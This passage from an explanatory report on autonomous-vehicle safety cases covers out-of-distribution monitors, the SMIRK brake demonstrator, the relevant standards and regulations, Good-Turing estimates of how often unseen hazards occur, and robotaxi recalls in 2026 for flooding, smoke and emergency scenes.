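All five claims have to hold. The company can answer a defeater with more evidence, a change to the shuttle or a narrower claim. For example, it could claim a benefit only for objects visible from at least 30 metres away.

The monitor has to catch the objects that the network misses, so a good detection rate in the first row isn't enough. Suppose the network misses 10% of unfamiliar objects and the monitor misses 20%. If these failures are independent, 2% of the objects get past both. But if the monitor's 20% includes everything that the network misses, 10% still get past both, because the monitor catches none of the network's misses. The company has to test the two together and count the objects that both miss.

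Joint failures are a particular concern when the monitor uses the perception network's own features. The York review calls this kind of monitor a filter, and it calls a monitor that wraps a second algorithm around the network a wrapper. A wrapper can be more independent of the network, but the company has to test that independence too, because two networks with similar training data may fail on the same objects.

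Published research is of limited help with the other claims. Hodge and colleagues found very few papers that report computing times, and even fewer that consider the worst-case time. Most research examines the effect of OOD data on the machine-learning component, not on the whole vehicle. Hodge and colleagues also criticise treating a detector's accuracy as a measure of safety, since a system that works 99% of the time may still fail often enough to cause serious harm.

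### SMIRK, a published safety case

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case for the machine-learning component of an emergency brake. SMIRK is a demonstration system that brakes for pedestrians in a driving simulator. Its radar detects an object ahead, and a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. The safety case follows AMLAS, a method from the University of York that covers the same stages as the review, from safety requirements to deployment.

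SMIRK also has an autoencoder that reconstructs the camera input. If the mean squared error between the input and its reconstruction is too large, the system rejects the input as unfamiliar. This error is not a likelihood, but it plays a similar role to a rareness score in the safety argument. The York review notes that reconstruction error is less accurate for inputs near the edge of the normal data, and that combining it with the Mahalanobis distance of the compressed code can help.

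SMIRK differs from the shuttle mainly in what it does after rejecting an input. It does not brake, because its autoencoder is meant to prevent braking for things the network mistakes for pedestrians. That is defensible for a driver-assistance system, because a human is still watching the road and an unnecessary emergency stop could cause a rear-end crash. A driverless car has nobody to take over immediately. If it ignored everything its monitor flagged as unfamiliar, it could hit the objects the monitor is supposed to protect it from. Its developer can reuse the structure of SMIRK's argument but needs a different response to rejected inputs.

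The simulator also makes it easier to argue that the data are complete. Borg and colleagues chose a very limited ODD and could generate images throughout it. A company whose cars drive in a real city can't list or record everything that might appear there.

### What standards and laws ask about unknown situations

Under the main safety standards, developers should reduce the risk from unknown situations and keep looking for new ones, but they can largely choose their own methods.

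ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards caused by functional insufficiencies, which are inadequacies in a system's design or performance rather than faults. For example, a camera may work as designed but fail to make out a pedestrian in glare. The standard groups scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Developers can test known hazardous scenarios directly. For unknown ones, they need evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable, for instance from long road tests or randomised simulations, and they have to monitor the system after release. A density search can help find unknown hazardous scenarios in the recordings so that engineers can test them.

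ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), which covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles, calls for safety requirements, suitable datasets, an argument that the AI component is safe, and measures to keep it safe during operation. Density scores could contribute to the evidence that the datasets are suitable and that the component remains safe in operation.

UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products first published in the US in 2020, requires a safety case, which should explain how the vehicle will cope if it leaves its ODD. The standard also calls for safety performance indicators, which measure whether the claims in the safety case still hold on the road. One indicator could be the number of new kinds of surprise per thousand kilometres. None of these three standards requires a density monitor.

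EU Regulation 2022/1426, which covers fully automated vehicles, and UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping on motorway-type roads, are legally binding where they apply. Both require the system to recognise the limits of its permitted conditions and to respond, for example by handing control to a driver or stopping safely. Assessors also examine how the manufacturer manages safety and monitors its vehicles in use. A car can check many of the permitted conditions with a map, a speedometer and a rain sensor, so it can meet this requirement without estimating density. An unexpected object, such as a sofa, on a permitted road in permitted weather would not count as leaving those conditions.

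The US has no comparable federal standard for how well an automated system drives. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, has only started work on one, according to its *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers*. It has also begun to draft its first major guidance for developers since 2017. Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026) reports that a three-year, $5 million partnership with an industry body will support work on the standard. NHTSA aims to finish the standard before the current presidential term ends, according to TTNews' *Zoox recalls robotaxis after navigation issues through smoke*. Until then, its main tools are defect investigations and recalls, which it says it will continue to use.

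Density scores may be a poor fit for a future US standard. NHTSA notes that the law sets strict requirements for objective tests. A score depends on each company's features and training data, so a 12 could mean a mattress on the road for one company's car and light rain for another's. Regulators could more easily measure how each car responds to a mattress on a test track.

### Estimating how much remains unseen

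A safety case also needs an estimate of how often the car will encounter something entirely new. The total probability that the density model assigns to regions without training data is an unreliable estimate of this, because it depends mainly on the assumed shape of the tail. The recordings barely constrain that shape, as the earlier comparison of Gaussian and Laplace models showed.

A density model doesn't count how many kinds of unusual object appear in the data. Twenty low-density images may show twenty different objects or the same sofa from twenty angles, so a person or another program has to decide which images show the same kind of object.

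Once someone has done this sorting, the team can use a method that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, based on an idea of Alan Turing's. Suppose a fleet drives a million kilometres, and 40 kinds of surprise turn up exactly once, each in a different kilometre. If we picked one of the million kilometres at random, the chance that it contained a kind found nowhere else would be 40 in a million. The next kilometre is in almost the same position, so

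chance of a new kind in the next kilometre ≈ 40 / 1,000,000 = 1 / 25,000

The fleet should therefore expect a new kind about every 25,000 km.

To see why this works, suppose one kind of surprise occurs with probability p in each kilometre. The chance of finding it exactly once in N kilometres is N × p × (1 − p)^(N−1). Dividing by N gives p × (1 − p)^(N−1), which is the chance that it is absent from N − 1 kilometres and appears in the next. Summing this over all kinds gives the chance of a new one. The method doesn't require knowing p or the number of kinds.

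A count of 40 typically varies by about 6, so the true interval could plausibly be between 19,000 and 36,000 km. The estimate also assumes that future driving resembles past driving, and a move to a new city could make surprises much more frequent.

Missed surprises are a more serious problem if the team relies on a density model to find them. If the model finds only half of the 40, the estimate becomes one new kind every 50,000 km, so poor detection makes the car look safer. The team can check for this by having people review a random sample of drives without seeing the model's scores.

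Even a correct estimate doesn't show how many kinds of surprise remain or how quickly more driving will reveal them. The table compares two imaginary worlds in which a team fixes each kind after finding it once.

| | 109 kinds, each once per million km | 40,000 kinds, each once per billion km |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds seen exactly once in the first million km | 40 | 40 |
| Kinds seen exactly twice | 20 | 0.02 |
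| Kinds still unseen | 40 | 39,960 |
| Distance to the next new kind after 1 million km | 25,000 km | 25,000 km |
| Distance to the next new kind after 5 million km | 1.4 million km | 25,100 km |

After a million kilometres, the expected rate of new surprises is the same in both worlds. After five million, the team in the first world has found almost every kind of surprise, while the team in the second has fixed about 200 kinds and still encounters new ones almost as often as before.

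Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, described this problem in *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018). If most of the risk comes from a huge number of very rare situations, fixing each one after it occurs hardly reduces the total risk. The York review also warns that a statistical assessment is unlikely to establish good coverage because of the long tail of unseen scenarios.

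Seeing twenty kinds of hazard twice suggests that the team is starting to encounter the same ones again, while seeing none twice suggests a long tail of rare kinds. Real traffic probably contains a mixture of recurring and extremely rare hazards, so many of the rare ones may remain unseen even when many other kinds have appeared twice.

A car can handle many new situations without having learned them individually, so a heavy tail doesn't by itself make it unsafe. For example, a car that stops for any large object doesn't have to recognise a piano. If one new kind of surprise in 1,000 caused a serious crash, there would be 25 million km between such crashes in the example. The safety case therefore needs evidence about how the car responds to surprises as well as how often they occur. Tests with object categories withheld from training can provide some of the evidence about how it responds.

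### Floods, smoke and emergency scenes in 2026

On 20 April 2026, floodwater in San Antonio swept away an unoccupied Waymo robotaxi, and crews recovered it four days later, according to WPXI's *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads* (2026). Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* reports that the road had a speed limit of 40 mph (64 km/h) and that the resulting recall covered 3,791 vehicles.

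NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a defect in which the car, on faster roads, might slow down but not stop after detecting a lane that could be impassable because of flooding. A density alarm would have added little at that point, because the software had already detected the hazard and the car needed a better response to it.

A density score might have been more useful beforehand. WPXI reports that another Waymo vehicle had to be pulled out of high water in the same city on 4 April. Engineers could have used pictures from that incident to search for similar drives, or ranked recordings from wet days by rarity. Either search might have found other cars that slowed down for water and then drove on. Success would have depended on how many flooded roads were in the density model's training data.

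While it worked on a full remedy, Waymo tightened its weather restrictions and updated its maps, according to NHTSA. This in effect narrowed the ODD, which a developer can do quickly, without waiting for enough new data to retrain a model.

Heavy smoke is a more promising case for a density monitor. On 20 June, an unoccupied robotaxi from Zoox, Amazon's driverless-car company, entered a fire scene obscured by smoke and not marked with cones. It braked hard while trying to steer away, stopped, and then reversed with guidance from a remote worker. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), Zoox reported that its software might fail to detect and respond to heavy smoke. The recall covered 105 vehicles, and nobody was hurt.

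Thick smoke, like fog, can change most of a camera image. In tests by Keser and colleagues, the best monitor detected dense artificial fog but often missed light fog, so a similar monitor might have flagged the smoke once it was thick. It is less clear whether it would have done so before the car reached the scene, because distant smoke covers only a small part of the image.

The right response is also hard to choose. A car that stops as soon as smoke surrounds it may block a fire engine. It would be better to stop or turn off before reaching the scene, but the car would need to know where the scene is and which way is clear, and a whole-image density score provides neither. Zoox's remedy improved both smoke detection and the car's response, and in the interim the company strengthened its procedures for keeping cars away from active fires.

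Other recalls that year also involved both perception and decisions. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes Waymo cars that could drive at speed into freeway construction zones if they failed to recognise the zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. A density monitor could help with the first problem if the zone looked unusual. It would probably miss the second, because the cones and the other hazards might all be familiar.

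In November, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles because they had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). A police officer standing in the road can have much the same image features as any other pedestrian, and those features may leave out the small hand movement that gives the scene its meaning.

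On 8 July, NHTSA (2026) wrote to developers about a pattern of driverless cars entering active emergency scenes, blocking ambulances and firefighters, or failing to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and cones. NHTSA said that such scenes are not rare or extreme "edge cases" and called the failure to handle them a functional insufficiency, the term used in ISO 21448.

A scene that is rare on any one trip can still be routine for a fleet. Waymo provides more than half a million trips a week, according to WPXI. If only one trip in 10,000 passed an emergency scene, its cars would encounter such scenes more than 50 times a week. A high rareness score for such a scene would therefore mean that the training data contain too few examples of something the cars are certain to meet, and it wouldn't excuse a failure to handle it. A developer can't easily exclude emergency scenes from the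 ODD, since a fire can break out on any street and the car would still have to recognise it.

The smoke recall also shows how much an estimate of unseen hazards depends on how people group events. Zoox reported that the June incident was the only one of its kind it had experienced. If a team treats heavy smoke at a fire as a separate kind of event, it has seen that kind once, which raises the estimated rate of new kinds. If the team instead groups the incident with flares, cones and flashing lights, the estimate does not rise, because the industry has met that kind many times.
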